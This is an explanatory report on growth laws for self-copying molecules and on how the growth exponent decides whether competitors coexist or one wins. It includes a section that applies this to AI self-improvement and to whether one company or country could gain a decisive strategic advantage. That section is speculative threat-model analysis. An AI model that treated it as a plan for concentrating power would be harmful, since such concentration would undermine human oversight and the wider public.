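# Hyperbolic and Parabolic Growth: When Self-Reinforcing Growth Leaves One Winner and When Many Survive

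## Growth laws and the question of who survives

Hyperbolic and parabolic growth are two departures from exponential growth, and both occur in self-reinforcing processes. Something that grows exponentially adds the same percentage every year, whatever its size. Under parabolic growth, the percentage falls as size increases. Under hyperbolic growth, it rises so steeply that the predicted size becomes infinite at a finite time. Chemists have measured parabolic growth in molecules that copy themselves. Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster, two theorists of the origin of life, argued that only hyperbolic growth could have fixed the genetic code.

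The difference between hyperbolic and parabolic growth matters most when several self-reinforcing competitors depend on one limited supply. The growth law then strongly affects whether many survive or one takes everything. Biologists and chemists developed this idea for molecules. People who think about artificial intelligence now ask, similarly, whether the leading company or country will stay ahead if AI speeds up the development of better AI.

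### Things that make more of themselves

A replicator is anything whose presence leads to more copies of itself. The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word in 1976, using it for genes and for memes, which are words, songs, concepts and other cultural items that people pass on by imitation. Autocatalysis is a related idea in chemistry. A catalyst speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. In autocatalysis, the product of a reaction is also its catalyst, so the more product there is, the faster more of it forms. Zachar and Szathmáry (2010) argue in *A New Replicator* that replication is basically autocatalysis.

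The formose reaction, which makes sugars out of formaldehyde, is a simple case. Formaldehyde has one carbon atom, and the reaction also needs a little glycolaldehyde, which has two. A glycolaldehyde molecule picks up a formaldehyde and becomes glyceraldehyde, with three carbons. That picks up another formaldehyde and becomes a four-carbon sugar, a tetrose, which splits into two molecules of glycolaldehyde that can both repeat the cycle. In the simulations of *Mathematical modeling reveals spontaneous emergence of self-replication in chemical reaction systems*, with formaldehyde held at a constant level, all three sugars grow exponentially. In a real flask, however, side reactions eventually turn the ingredients into inert by-products, as Szathmáry (2000) points out in *The evolution of replicators*.

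A replicator has to turn raw material into new copies faster than the copies decay. Zachar and Szathmáry give pouring one glass of water into two as an example of something that is not multiplication, because it produces two portions but no more water.

To compete as rival types, replicators must also produce copies of their own type. Szathmáry illustrates this with an example from the biologist John Maynard Smith. A fire spreads autocatalytically, but its colour and heat depend on the conditions around it, not on whether a match or a burner started it, so fires have no lineages. Lineages do exist for a strand of DNA that serves as the template for its own sequence. *The monetary growth order* (von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry, 2012) compares the requirement to a bank's duty to add interest to the account that earned it.

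Ideas can replicate too. Szathmáry's example is Newton's second law, which a teacher can explain to a roomful of students, some of whom will teach it to others. The students learn it by trying out guesses until their performance comes close enough to the teacher's, not by copying the wiring of the teacher's brain.

Ideas also help people find other ideas, and this matters more for AI. Calculus helped physicists work out mechanics, and a good programming tool makes the next tool easier to write. The new idea differs from the old one, so nothing copies itself in the strict sense, but the stock of knowledge grows, and a larger stock speeds up further additions. Zachar and Szathmáry's account gives some support to a looser sense of copying, because it allows parent and offspring to differ completely in structure so long as the offspring does the same job in the cycle. A useful idea that leads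 to another useful idea seems to meet that condition. Applying the account to ideas is still a stretch, because ideas, unlike molecules of glycolaldehyde, have no agreed unit for counting.

### The growth order

The strength of the feedback is a matter of degree, and one equation covers the whole range:

dx/dt = k x^p

Here x is the amount present and dx/dt is the speed at which it grows. The rate constant k is the efficiency of the replicator apart from its size. The exponent p is the growth order, and it expresses how strongly the present amount acts on growth. If p is 0, the amount has no influence at all and x rises by a fixed quantity each year, like simple interest. If p is 1, doubling the amount doubles the speed, and the result is compound interest. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry, who carried the equation over from chemistry to money, give the solution for every p except 1, with x₀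 as the starting amount:

x(t) = [x₀^(1−p) + (1−p) k t]^(1/(1−p))

At p = 1 the solution is x₀ e^(kt). The table below applies these formulas to four replicators. All start from an amount of 1 with k = 0.1, so each initially grows at 10 per cent a year.

| Growth order | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 9.9 | Year 20 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 (linear) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 3 | 6 |
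| p = 1/2 (parabolic) | 1 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 4 | 12.25 |
| p = 1 (exponential) | 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 7.39 | 148 |
| p = 2 (hyperbolic) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none | none |

For the first five years the rows stay close together, and slightly noisy data from that period would make the first three hard to tell apart. By year 50 the exponential replicator is twelve times as large as the parabolic one. The hyperbolic replicator has no value after year 10 because its equation reaches infinity then. Piñero and Solé (2018), in *Nonequilibrium entropic bounds for Darwinian replicators*, give the time for p = 2 as 1/(k x₀), which here is 1/0.1, or ten years.

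The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in a finite time because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The hyperbolic replicator takes 5 years to go from 1 to 2, then 2.5 years to reach 4 and 1.25 to reach 8, and the endless series of intervals adds up to only ten years. The exponential replicator doubles every 6.9 years. The parabolic replicator takes longer with each doubling, about 8 years for the first, 12 for the second and 17 for the third. No real quantity becomes infinite. The formaldehyde or something else runs out, and the equation stops applying some time before the ten years are up.

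The same contrast appears in the relative growth rate, (dx/dt)/x, which is growth per unit already present and equals k x^(p−1). The parabolic replicator's relative rate has dropped from 10 per cent a year to 5 by the time it reaches 4, while the hyperbolic one's has climbed to 100 per cent by the time it reaches 10. Strazewski (2019), in *The Beginning of Systems Chemistry*, explains that each generation leaves fewer descendants per parent than the one before when p is below 1, the same number when p equals 1, and more when p is above 1.

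Growth with p below 1 is called sub-exponential. Parabolic growth is the case p = 1/2, in which the amount rises roughly with the square of time. Growth with p above 1 is called hyperbolic. Super-exponential is a broader term for any growth whose relative rate keeps rising with the amount, whether or not the amount becomes infinite in a finite time.

The exponent p depends on how replicators copy themselves. In Piñero and Solé's summary, simple replicators make copies alone, which gives p = 1. If two copies must come together to produce a third, the growth rate is proportional to the square of the amount, so p = 2. If each new copy tends to stick to the molecule that made it, and the pair can't replicate until it separates, then p = 1/2 under suitable conditions.

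### A limit on the total

The four rows of the table could describe replicators growing in four separate flasks, where none affects the others. Replicators compete only when they share a limit, and chemists can impose one with a flow reactor, also called a chemostat. Food molecules flow steadily into the vessel, and an outflow carries away part of the mixture. The replicators turn the food into copies of themselves. The outflow removes each type in proportion to how common it is, so a type survives only if it copies itself as fast as the outflow removes it.

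Theorists often work with a tidier version, a selection constraint, which is a limit on the total that makes one competitor's gain another's loss. Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*, take theirs from Eigen's work of 1971. For two types whose amounts always add up to 1, it reads:

dx₁/dt = k₁ x₁^p − x₁ (k₁ x₁^p + k₂ x₂^p)

The first term on the right is the production of type 1. The bracket is the combined production of both types, which the outflow must match to hold the total at 1. Type 1's share of the outflow equals its share of the vessel's contents.

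For example, suppose p is 1, each type fills half the vessel, and the rate constants are 0.10 and 0.05. At that moment the stronger type produces 0.05 a year and the weaker 0.025. The outflow removes 0.075, half of it from each, so the stronger type gains 0.0125 a year and the weaker loses 0.0125. Alone in a flask, the weaker type would have grown by 5 per cent a year for as long as the food lasted, but here the limit on the total makes it decline. Meszéna and Szathmáry add that other kinds of selection constraint lead to the same result for exponential growers.

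Zachar and Szathmáry cite earlier work showing that relative concentrations change in the same way whether resources are limited or unlimited, so the slower replicator ends up extremely dilute in either case. However, it goes extinct only when resources are limited. In a vessel of fixed size, a type whose share keeps shrinking eventually has no molecules left, whereas with unlimited food it could keep increasing forever while its share approached zero. This difference matters little to a chemist comparing concentrations, but it matters a good deal to a small country in a fast-growing world economy, which can keep growing even as its share shrinks.

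### The claim

When the total is limited, the outcome in the simplest models depends on p. If p is below 1, all the competitors survive, at levels that depend on their efficiency. If p is exactly 1, the most efficient competitor eliminates the others, however small it was at the start. If p is above 1, a competitor with a large enough early lead wins, and a better competitor that arrives later in small numbers cannot displace it.

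Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, repeat the labels that biologists use for the three outcomes: "survival of everybody", "survival of the fittest" and "survival of the common". These labels make the results sound firmer than they are, because the underlying models assume that all competitors share one growth order, that each rate constant stays fixed, and that the mixture is well stirred. "Survival of everybody" needs care even for the replicating molecules that chemists study. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, explicitly modelled how copies stick together, where simpler models had only assumed the effect of sticking on growth, and found well-defined limits to how many types can coexist.

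The researchers who worked out these growth laws wanted to know how life began. Before there were enzymes, molecules resembling RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) would have had to copy themselves unaided. *From Replicators to Reproducers* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1997) argues that the first molecules to copy by template would have grown more slowly than exponentially. Under exponential growth, the fastest copier would have driven out the rest when raw materials ran short, but a young living system needs several different molecules at once. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* describes avoiding that exclusion as the first task of any early community of replicators. Sub-exponential growth was one possible solution. Eigen and Schuster had proposed another, the hypercycle, a closed ring of replicators in which each helps the next.

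### From molecules to AI

Knowledge about how to build AI systems has always helped researchers find more of it, but human researchers were the slow part of that loop. If AI systems do the research that improves AI, better systems find improvements faster, so capability speeds its own growth, much as glycolaldehyde does. The value of p then depends on whether each round of improvement makes the next proportionally slower, equally fast, or faster. If each round makes the next faster, a company with a modest lead might pull away from its rivals for good.

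People disagree about whether self-reinforcing growth leaves one winner, and some see good arguments on both sides. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes the case that one national economy could pull away from the others. Suppose that the economy of the United States is eight times the size of Britain's. If both grow at the same exponential rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century. If both follow the same super-exponential path, with no trade and no copying of technology between them, the larger one grows faster and the gap keeps widening. If this went on long enough, the leader would produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output. The essay calls this exercise speculative and finds fairly convincing the objection that countries behind the frontier can copy the leader's discoveries. It also notes that most economists don't expect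 human-level AI to accelerate growth significantly.

An actor has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called in 2014 a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A company with most of the market, or a country with the best army, may fall well short of this. The opposite extreme is a multipolar outcome, in which several independent powers remain in contention and none can impose its will on all the others. Many outcomes lie between the two, including a world where one power leads comfortably but the rest still have influence.

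In a paper about interest on money, von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry expected, as highly likely, that the explosiveness of growth bears on coexistence "regardless of the nature of the competitors". Extending results from reactors to AI companies is also an inference, and it could fail in several ways. Companies, unlike molecules, can copy their rivals by hiring their engineers, buying their products and studying their papers. A company's efficiency also changes over time, whereas a strand's rate constant is fixed. And no outflow removes companies in proportion to their size. Companies do compete for chips, customers and investors, but the supply of all three can grow. In Forethought's scenario for a single dominant company, the leader buys the vast majority of the computing power available for AI. That would act as a selection constraint for as long as nobody could build more.

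## How the exponent decides a competition

One line of calculus yields all three outcomes. Take two competitors that share a reactor and have the same growth order p, and let φ stand for the fraction of each that the outflow removes per year. Their relative growth rates are then k₁ x₁^(p−1) − φ and k₂ x₂^(p−1) − φ. The ratio x₁/x₂ grows at the difference between them, much as an economy growing at 5 per cent gains about 2 per cent a year on one growing at 3. The outflow takes the same fraction from both, so it cancels:

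d ln(x₁/x₂)/dt = k₁ x₁^(p−1) − k₂ x₂^(p−1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the left-hand side is the relative growth rate of the ratio. Competitor 1 gains on competitor 2 whenever the right-hand side is positive. Calculations below that are not attributed to an author were done for this report, using this ratio equation and the solution of dx/dt = k x^p.

Because φ drops out, the equation also applies to replicators in separate flasks with unlimited food. Scarce food slows the contest but doesn't change its direction, because it multiplies both terms on the right by the same factor. For parabolic replicators, Karev and Koonin proved the stronger result that a reactor that holds the total constant passes through exactly the same sequence of shares as a population growing without limit, but at a different pace.

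For any p except 1, the two terms on the right balance at a single ratio:

x₁/x₂ = (k₁/k₂)^(1/(1−p))

What matters is whether a mixture that is slightly off this balance ratio returns to it or moves further away.

### Growth orders below 1

When p is below 1, the exponent p−1 is negative, so a competitor's relative growth rate falls as it becomes more common. If the ratio of competitor 1 to competitor 2 rises above its balance value, competitor 1's relative growth rate drops below its rival's and the ratio falls back. If the ratio is below that value, it rises. The balance is therefore stable, and both survive.

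Suppose the contents of a vessel add up to 1, and almost all of them are a type with k = 0.10. A newcomer with k = 0.05 arrives at one millionth of the total. At p = 1/2, the newcomer's term in the ratio equation is 0.05 × (10^−6)^(−1/2), or 50 a year, compared with 0.10 for the resident, so the newcomer multiplies rapidly despite being half as efficient. Kamimura and Kaneko (2017) use this argument in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* to show that a rare type can always invade when growth is sub-exponential.

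The value of p strongly affects how evenly the two then share the vessel. The table gives the balance ratio for three efficiency gaps, calculated for this report.

| Growth order | 10% more efficient | Twice as efficient | Ten times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 1.1 | 2 | 10 |
| p = 1/2 | 1.21 | 4 | 100 |
| p = 0.9 | 2.6 | 1,024 | 10^10 |
| p = 0.99 | 13,781 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 10^100 |

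At p = 1/2, the ratio of the replicators' numbers is the square of the ratio of their efficiencies, so a tenfold difference in efficiency gives a hundredfold difference in numbers, the example von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry use. They describe this as coexistence in which the stronger replicator benefits disproportionately without pushing the weaker one out. The starting amounts don't affect the final ratio. Sakref and Rivoire (2023) reach the same ratio in *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts*, using a model that tracks the food explicitly instead of fixing the total.

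In the bottom row, the competitors coexist only in theory. No laboratory vessel holds 10^30 strands, so a competitor outnumbered by that factor would in practice have no molecules left. The approach to balance is also slow when p is close to 1, because near the balance ratio the remaining deviation shrinks at (1−p) times the outflow rate. In a reactor with an outflow of one volume per day, the deviation falls to about a third in two days at p = 1/2, but takes a hundred days at p = 0.99. An observer who watched for a week could easily mistake growth of order 0.99 for exponential growth, and its selection for ordinary Darwinian selection.

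Varga and Szathmáry proved in 1997, in *An Extremum Principle for Parabolic Competition*, that for any number of types, parabolic growth with a constant total has one equilibrium, at which all the types are present. Each type's share is proportional to k^(1/(1−p)). Karev and Koonin work through an example with 100 types at p = 1/2, with rate constants from 0.01 to 1.00 in equal steps. Each share is then proportional to the square of the rate constant, so the most efficient type ends with about 3 per cent of the total and a type half as efficient with about 0.7 per cent. At p = 0.9 the most efficient type would hold about 10 per cent. Karev and Koonin also found that a mixture of 10,000 types reached equilibrium about ten times sooner than a mixture of 100, because each type was scarcer and so grew faster per copy.

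Part of this result comes from a flaw in the model. The relative growth rate k x^(p−1) becomes infinite as x approaches zero, which no real molecule can achieve. Karev and Berezovskaya (2018), in *Struggle for Existence*, call this the only mathematical reason why everybody survives, and Kovács and colleagues treat the unlimited diversity as an artefact of the simplified equation. The flaw matters most in extreme cases, such as the newcomer at one millionth. When two types have similar efficiencies, the balance ratio is close to 1 and neither has to become rare, so their predicted coexistence depends much less on how the equation behaves near zero.

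### Exponential growth

At p = 1 the amounts vanish from the right-hand side, which becomes k₁ − k₂. No balance ratio exists unless the rate constants are equal. The ratio grows or shrinks at a constant percentage forever:

x₁/x₂ = (starting ratio) × e^((k₁−k₂)t)

The competitor with the larger k eventually outnumbers the other by an arbitrarily large factor. A head start for the slower one only delays this. If the faster type has k = 0.10 per year, the slower has k = 0.05, and the faster one starts at a millionth of its rival's amount, it catches up after ln(10^6)/0.05, or about 276 years. If a newcomer instead starts at a millionth of the resident's amount with k = 0.05 against the resident's 0.10, it shrinks relative to the resident and disappears.

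Under exponential growth, a small difference in growth rate is enough to leave one winner, but this takes time. *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* (2018) repeats the ecologist Garrett Hardin's example of two species with doubling rates of 1.01 and 1. Their ratio, 2^(0.01t), tends to infinity, but it reaches only 2 after the slower species has doubled 100 times, and about 1,000 after 1,000 doublings. The paper also points out that the conclusion depends heavily on exponential growth, as the table above shows. At p = 1/2, a 1 per cent advantage would settle at a ratio of 1.02.

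Karev and Berezovskaya object that this proof of the survival of the fittest works only if every type grows without bound, and is therefore useless as a justification of Darwinian selection. The objection holds for replicators with unlimited food but not for a flow reactor. There the total stays constant, but the outflow cancels from the ratio equation, so the worse type's share shrinks just as fast as it does with unlimited food.

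Their other, more troublesome finding is that the outcome depends on the kind of limit on growth, as well as on whether a limit exists. Suppose that growth slows for everyone as the total approaches some capacity, and that nothing removes existing copies. Two types start with 1 unit each, have rate constants of 0.10 and 0.05, and share a capacity of 100. The slowdown multiplies both relative growth rates by the same shrinking factor, so the ratio keeps shifting towards the faster type until the factor reaches zero. The types end at about 90.5 and 9.5 units. Karev and Berezovskaya prove in general that all types survive when exponential growers with different growth rates share one capacity in this way. If crowding instead kills existing copies, only the fittest type survives. Births continue at full speed and deaths take the same fraction of each type, so the difference in birth rates keeps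 changing the ratio. Exponential growth therefore leaves one winner only if existing copies are continually removed and replaced. Similarly, a company that has stopped growing in a saturated market does not lose its customers merely because a rival would have grown faster.

### Growth orders above 1

When p is above 1, p−1 is positive and a competitor's relative growth rate rises with its size. The balance ratio still exists, and the formula for it is unchanged, but now the mixture moves away from it. If competitor 1 exceeds the balance by a little, its relative growth rate exceeds its rival's. It therefore gains, which raises its relative rate further. Competitor 1 wins if, at the start,

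k₁ x₁^(p−1) > k₂ x₂^(p−1)

and loses if the inequality points the other way.

For example, suppose p = 2, the total amount in the vessel is fixed at 1, and the rate constants are 0.1 for competitor 1 and 0.2 for competitor 2. The two are balanced when competitor 1 holds two-thirds of the vessel. If competitor 1 starts with 70 per cent, it grows at 0.07 per unit against its rival's 0.06, and it takes over the vessel despite having half the rate constant. If it starts with 60 per cent, the rates are 0.06 and 0.08, and it dies out. Kamimura and Kaneko show that a vessel full of either type is stable against a small amount of the other. A newcomer at one millionth of the resident's amount would need a rate constant more than a million times the resident's to gain ground.

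That protection weakens as p approaches 1. Against a rival twice as efficient, an incumbent is safe if it is more than twice as large at p = 2, four times at p = 1.5, 1,024 times at p = 1.1, and about 10^30 times at p = 1.01. These thresholds equal the balance ratios in the table for exponents the same distance below 1. For example, 1/(p−1) at p = 1.1 equals 1/(1−p) at p = 0.9. Growth just above exponential therefore gives an established competitor very little protection from a clearly more efficient one, unless the newcomer starts extremely small.

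The condition is easy to misstate. Equation (6) of von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry's paper, which covers p = 2, has a misprinted subscript, so the starting amount of competitor A appears on both sides of each comparison, where one side should have the starting amount of B. They correctly state beneath it that the product of efficiency and initial concentration decides the winner. But they wrongly give a final ratio of 1 when the two products are equal. In that case the mixture stays at the balance ratio, which at p = 2 is k₂/k₁, and this equals 1 only if the efficiencies are equal too. Karev and Berezovskaya identify the winner of hyperbolic competition as the type with the largest k x at the start, which is right for p = 2 but not in general. At p = 3, a type with k = 1 and an amount of 2 beats a type with k = 3 and an amount of 1, because 1 × 2² exceeds 3 × 1², even though its k x is smaller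 (2 against 3).

The general solution of the growth law leads to the same threshold for competitors in separate flasks. When p is above 1, the bracket in that solution, x₀^(1−p) + (1−p) k t, shrinks steadily, and x becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. The date is

t* = 1 / [(p−1) k x₀^(p−1)]

The time a quantity takes to reach infinity is the inverse of its initial relative growth rate, divided by p−1. A quantity that starts out growing at 10 per cent a year reaches infinity after 10 years at p = 2, after 20 at p = 1.5 and after 100 at p = 1.1. The competitor with the higher initial relative growth rate, k x₀^(p−1), reaches infinity first and wins. Suppose at p = 2 that one competitor starts at 1 with k = 0.1 and another at 0.4 with k = 0.2. The first reaches infinity after 10 years and the second would take 12.5. After 10 years the second has reached only 2, although it is twice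 as efficient.

Nothing becomes infinite in a reactor with a constant total, so the reactor never reaches t*, the time at which free growth would become infinite. Karev and Koonin's change of clock explains how. Their proof concerns parabolic growth, but the step that converts between reactor time and free-growth time works for any p. When p is above 1, each unit of reactor time corresponds to a shorter and shorter stretch of free-growth time, so the reactor gets ever closer to t* without reaching it. Meanwhile, the winner's share approaches 100 per cent and the loser's approaches zero.

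In hyperbolic growth, the competitor with 70 per cent of the vessel gains share from the first moment, at ordinary population sizes, long before the equation predicts an infinite population. This makes one of Karev and Berezovskaya's criticisms seem too harsh for the hyperbolic case. They object that departures from Darwinian selection, in both hyperbolic and parabolic growth, begin just where the equation becomes unrealistic.

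### How a lead grows between equals

Now suppose that both competitors have the same k and p, differ only in their starting amounts, and don't affect each other. The lead can be measured in two ways, which can behave very differently. The lead ratio is how many times larger the leader is than the follower. The time lag is how long ago the leader was the size the follower is now.

The solution shows that x^(1−p) changes at the same constant speed for leader and follower, so the difference between their values of x^(1−p) never changes. Let the leader start ahead by a fraction d (0.05 for a 5 per cent head start), and let G be the factor by which the leader has grown since then. Dividing that constant difference by the leader's current x^(1−p) gives

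(lead ratio)^(p−1) = 1 + G^(p−1) × [(1+d)^(p−1) − 1]

At p = 2 the lead ratio simplifies to 1 + G d. A 5 per cent head start becomes a ratio of 1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6 after the leader has grown a hundredfold. The formula does not apply at p = 1, but the ratio equation shows that equal exponential growers keep their ratio forever. The next table, also calculated for this report, follows a 5 per cent head start.

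| Growth order | Leader has grown 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1/2 | 1.015 | 1.005 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| p = 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| p = 1.1 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| p = 1.5 | 1.16 | 1.55 | 3.17 | 660 |
| p = 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 51 | 50,001 |

At p = 1.1, growth by a factor of a million turns a 5 per cent lead into a 21 per cent lead, which few people would call dominance. Yet this growth is super-exponential and would reach infinity in a finite time. So a small lead may not become decisive even when p exceeds 1. The outcome also depends on how far p exceeds 1 and on how much growth takes place before something stops it.

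The closer the exponent p is to 1, the more the follower grows before the leader's size becomes infinite. If the leader starts 5 per cent ahead, the follower grows 21-fold in that time at p = 2, about 1,700-fold at p = 1.5, and about 10^23-fold at p = 1.1. At p = 1.1, any real process would run out of room long before the leader could get far ahead.

Under sub-exponential growth, the ratio between two competitors shrinks, though the absolute gap may not. For example, two replicators with p = 1/2 and k = 0.1 that start at 4 and 1 reach 49 and 36 after 100 years. The ratio falls from 4 to 1.36, while the difference rises from 3 to 13.

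The time lag stays constant throughout. The growth rate depends only on the amount present, so a follower that reaches the leader's old size then grows exactly as the leader did. At p = 2 and k = 0.1, a follower starting at 1 would reach infinity after 10 years and a leader starting at 1.05 after 9.52 years, a lag of 0.48 years. The leader reaches 105 after 9.43 years, when the follower is at 17.5, and the follower reaches 105 after 9.90 years, still 0.48 years behind. With the same lag, the leader is 5 per cent larger than the follower at the start and six times as large when it reaches 105.

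The lead ratio is therefore the factor by which the leader has grown during the latest lag. A rival can remain "six months behind" while the leader's advantage grows from harmless to overwhelming over a few years. The lag stays constant only if both competitors have the same rate constant and each one's growth depends on its own size, not on the calendar date or the other's progress. In a reactor with a fixed total, the follower does not retrace the leader's path, because the leader's gain is the follower's loss.

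### Leads without a date of infinity

The reasoning about lags also applies to growth laws that aren't powers of x. For any law dx/dt = f(x), dividing by x shows that the ratio of leader to follower grows at a relative rate equal to the leader's f(x)/x minus the follower's. A lead therefore widens when the relative growth rate rises with size, stays constant when the rate is constant, and narrows when the rate falls with size. This is why the larger economy pulls away from the smaller in Forethought's argument about countries, even if growth never reaches infinity.

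Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If continued, this pattern produces a curve of about e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which eventually outgrows every exponential but is finite on every date. If a follower repeats the curve three months behind, because its growth rate depends on its own progress, the leader is about 4 times as large in month 6, 23 times in month 12 and 850 times in month 24.

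A law has a date of infinity if the total time needed to pass through every size is finite. Passing through a small interval dx takes a time dx/f(x), so the integral of 1/f(x) from the starting amount x₀ to infinity must be finite. Forethought calls this the blow-up condition. For f(x) = x², the integral is 1/x₀. For f(x) = x log x, it is infinite, because the antiderivative of 1/(x log x) is log(log x), which increases without limit, though very slowly.

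The law dx/dt = k x log x is thus a useful test case, and Forethought suggests that AI research might follow it if each researcher contributed in proportion to the logarithm of their total number. It is simple to solve. The quantity log x grows exponentially at the rate k, so x = x₀^(e^(kt)), an exponential of an exponential. With equal k, the logarithm of the lead ratio also grows exponentially:

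lead ratio = (1+d)^(e^(kt))

The leader's relative lead therefore grows without limit, but neither competitor becomes infinitely large in finite time. The lead grows slowly compared with the leader's own size. Suppose that the follower starts at 10, the leader at 10.5, and k is 0.1. The leader's 5 per cent lead becomes 16 per cent after it has grown a hundredfold, and 40 per cent after it has grown a millionfold. It must grow by a factor of about 3 × 10^36 to become six times as large as the follower, whereas under hyperbolic growth with p = 2 it needs to grow only a hundredfold.

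Under this law, the competitor with the higher rate constant always wins in the end, as it would under exponential growth. Suppose an incumbent starts at a million with k = 0.1 and a newcomer at 100 with k = 0.2. If both grow freely, log x doubles twice as often for the newcomer. The newcomer falls further behind at first, but it catches up after 11 years, when both stand at 10^18, and then pulls ahead.

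If the same two compete in a reactor that holds the total near a million, the incumbent's relative growth rate is 0.1 × ln(1,000,000), about 1.4 a year, and the newcomer's is 0.2 × ln(100), about 0.9. The newcomer shrinks and dies out, as it would under hyperbolic growth. The outflow still cancels from the ratio equation, but it stops the sizes from rising, and under x log x the relative growth rates depend on the sizes. For a power law with a common exponent, the sign of the right-hand side depends only on the ratio of the two amounts, so the winner is the same under free growth and a constant total. For other laws the winners can differ, so a model without a limit on the total can predict the wrong one.

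When competitors have different growth orders, their growth in isolation does not always predict which one wins. In separate flasks, an exponential replicator eventually outgrows a parabolic one, whatever their rate constants. But Sakref and Rivoire showed that in a flow reactor the parabolic one can exclude the exponential one. In their equations, with both rate constants and the outflow rate set to 1, the exponential type can grow only while the food concentration is above 1. If the inflow carries food at a concentration of 1.5, the parabolic type alone lowers the concentration in the reactor to 0.82, so the exponential type dies out, although it could have survived there by itself. If the inflow concentration is 3, the parabolic type lowers it only to 1.30, so the exponential type can invade, and the two end in equal amounts.

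In their equations, an exponential type cannot exclude a parabolic one, because a parabolic type always grows when it is rare enough. Sakref and Rivoire add that real replicators whose copies stick together grow exponentially when very dilute, so an exponential rival could exclude them. A larger exponent therefore doesn't guarantee that a type wins when the total is limited, since a type with a smaller exponent and a larger rate constant may do better at the amounts the food supply allows.

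## Why self-copying molecules grow parabolically

When chemists built the first self-copying strands, finished copies stuck to the strands that had made them. This kept the strands from doubling in number at regular intervals, the way bacteria do. Chemists call this slowing product inhibition. It turns exponential growth into parabolic growth through a balance between single and paired strands.

### Copying on a template

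DNA is a chain of four kinds of base, abbreviated A, C, G and T. A binds to T, and C to G, so a single strand can line up the pieces of its own complement. *On the Growth Rate of Non-Enzymatic Molecular Replicators* (Fellermann and Rasmussen, 2011) divides the copying into three steps: fragments bind to the original strand, called the template, a chemical bond joins them, and the new strand separates from the template. Some sequences, such as CCGCGG, are their own complement when read in the opposite direction, so the new strand is identical to the template.

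Most laboratory replicators assemble their copies from two fragments, each half the length of the template. Copying base by base without enzymes gives little product in water, partly because some copies stop halfway and some strands lengthen at random.

The third step is difficult because the attraction that holds the fragments in place also holds the finished copy, and holds it more tightly, since the two halves can no longer leave one at a time. The template can't be used again until the copy separates from it. *Edge-effects dominate copying thermodynamics for finite-length molecular oligomers* (2020) reports that the attraction strengthens with length, so longer strands are harder to separate.

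### The square-root law

Let s be the concentration of free single strands and d the concentration of pairs. Each pair contains two strands, so the total is c = s + 2d. Pairs form when two free strands meet, at a speed proportional to s², and they fall apart at a speed proportional to d. If both processes are much faster than copying, they stay in balance, and d = K s². The pairing constant K is large for sticky strands. The total is then

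c = s + 2K s²

Only a free strand can act as a template. Suppose that the supply of fragments is constant and that each free strand produces copies at the rate a. Then

dc/dt = a s

When strands are plentiful, most of them are in pairs and the term 2K s² is much larger than s. The free concentration is then about √(c/2K), and

dc/dt ≈ a √(c/2K)

This is the growth law with p = 1/2 and k = a/√(2K). Quadrupling the total only doubles the number of working templates.

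When strands are rare, they seldom meet. The term 2K s² is then negligible, s is close to c, and dc/dt ≈ a c, which is exponential growth. The growth order changes smoothly between the two extremes. If f is the share of strands in pairs, the local growth order (the percentage rise in growth speed for a 1 per cent rise in the total) is 1/(1+f). The table uses K = 1.

| Total strands | Free strands | Share in pairs | Local growth order |
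|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 2% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 100 | 6.8 | 93% | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 70 | 99% | 0.50 |

Raising the total from 0.01 to 1 multiplies the free strands by about 50, while raising it from 100 to 10,000 multiplies them by only about 10. Fellermann and Rasmussen's full derivation also includes templates that carry one or two fragments, which changes the numbers but not the two limits.

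Growth changes from exponential to parabolic around a total strand concentration of 1/K, so the change depends on how readily strands pair. Kovács and colleagues found the same in their model, where fast pairing inhibits growth even at low concentrations, slow pairing does so only at very high ones, and replicators grow exponentially without pairing. In the exact equation, growth per strand can never exceed a, however rare the strand, which removes the flaw behind the prediction that every replicator survives.

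### Total and free strands

The x in the square-root law is the total, free and paired strands together. Kolchinsky (2021), in *A thermodynamic threshold for Darwinian evolution*, shows that the law looks quite different if x means only the free strands. For a wide class of copying mechanisms in a reactor at steady state, he proves that the net production of free strands has the form

κ⁺x − κ⁻x²

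where κ⁺ and κ⁻ are constants for given conditions in the reactor. Ecologists know this as logistic growth, in which a population grows exponentially at first and then levels off.

The model above shows where the second term comes from. With φ again standing for the fraction that the outflow removes, now per day, a steady state requires a s = φ (s + 2K s²). Moving the pairs to the left-hand side gives

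a s − 2φK s² = φ s

The left-hand side has Kolchinsky's form, with free strands lost in proportion to s² because they pair up and wash out. The molecules behave as before, and only the quantity on the axis has changed. Kolchinsky presents his result as a reconciliation with the experiments. He needed this reconciliation because his main theorem, which relates the energy spent on each copy to the smallest fitness difference that selection can act on, assumes the logistic form.

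The difference between the exact equation and the square-root law matters in a fast-flowing reactor. Suppose K = 1 and each free strand produces one copy a day. At an outflow of 0.5 per day, the exact equation gives a steady total of 1, and the square-root law gives 2. At an outflow of 1.2 per day, free strands wash out faster than they copy themselves and the replicator disappears, but the square-root law still gives a steady total of about 0.35. At that concentration most strands would be single, so the law does not apply.

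### Why stickiness both helps and hinders

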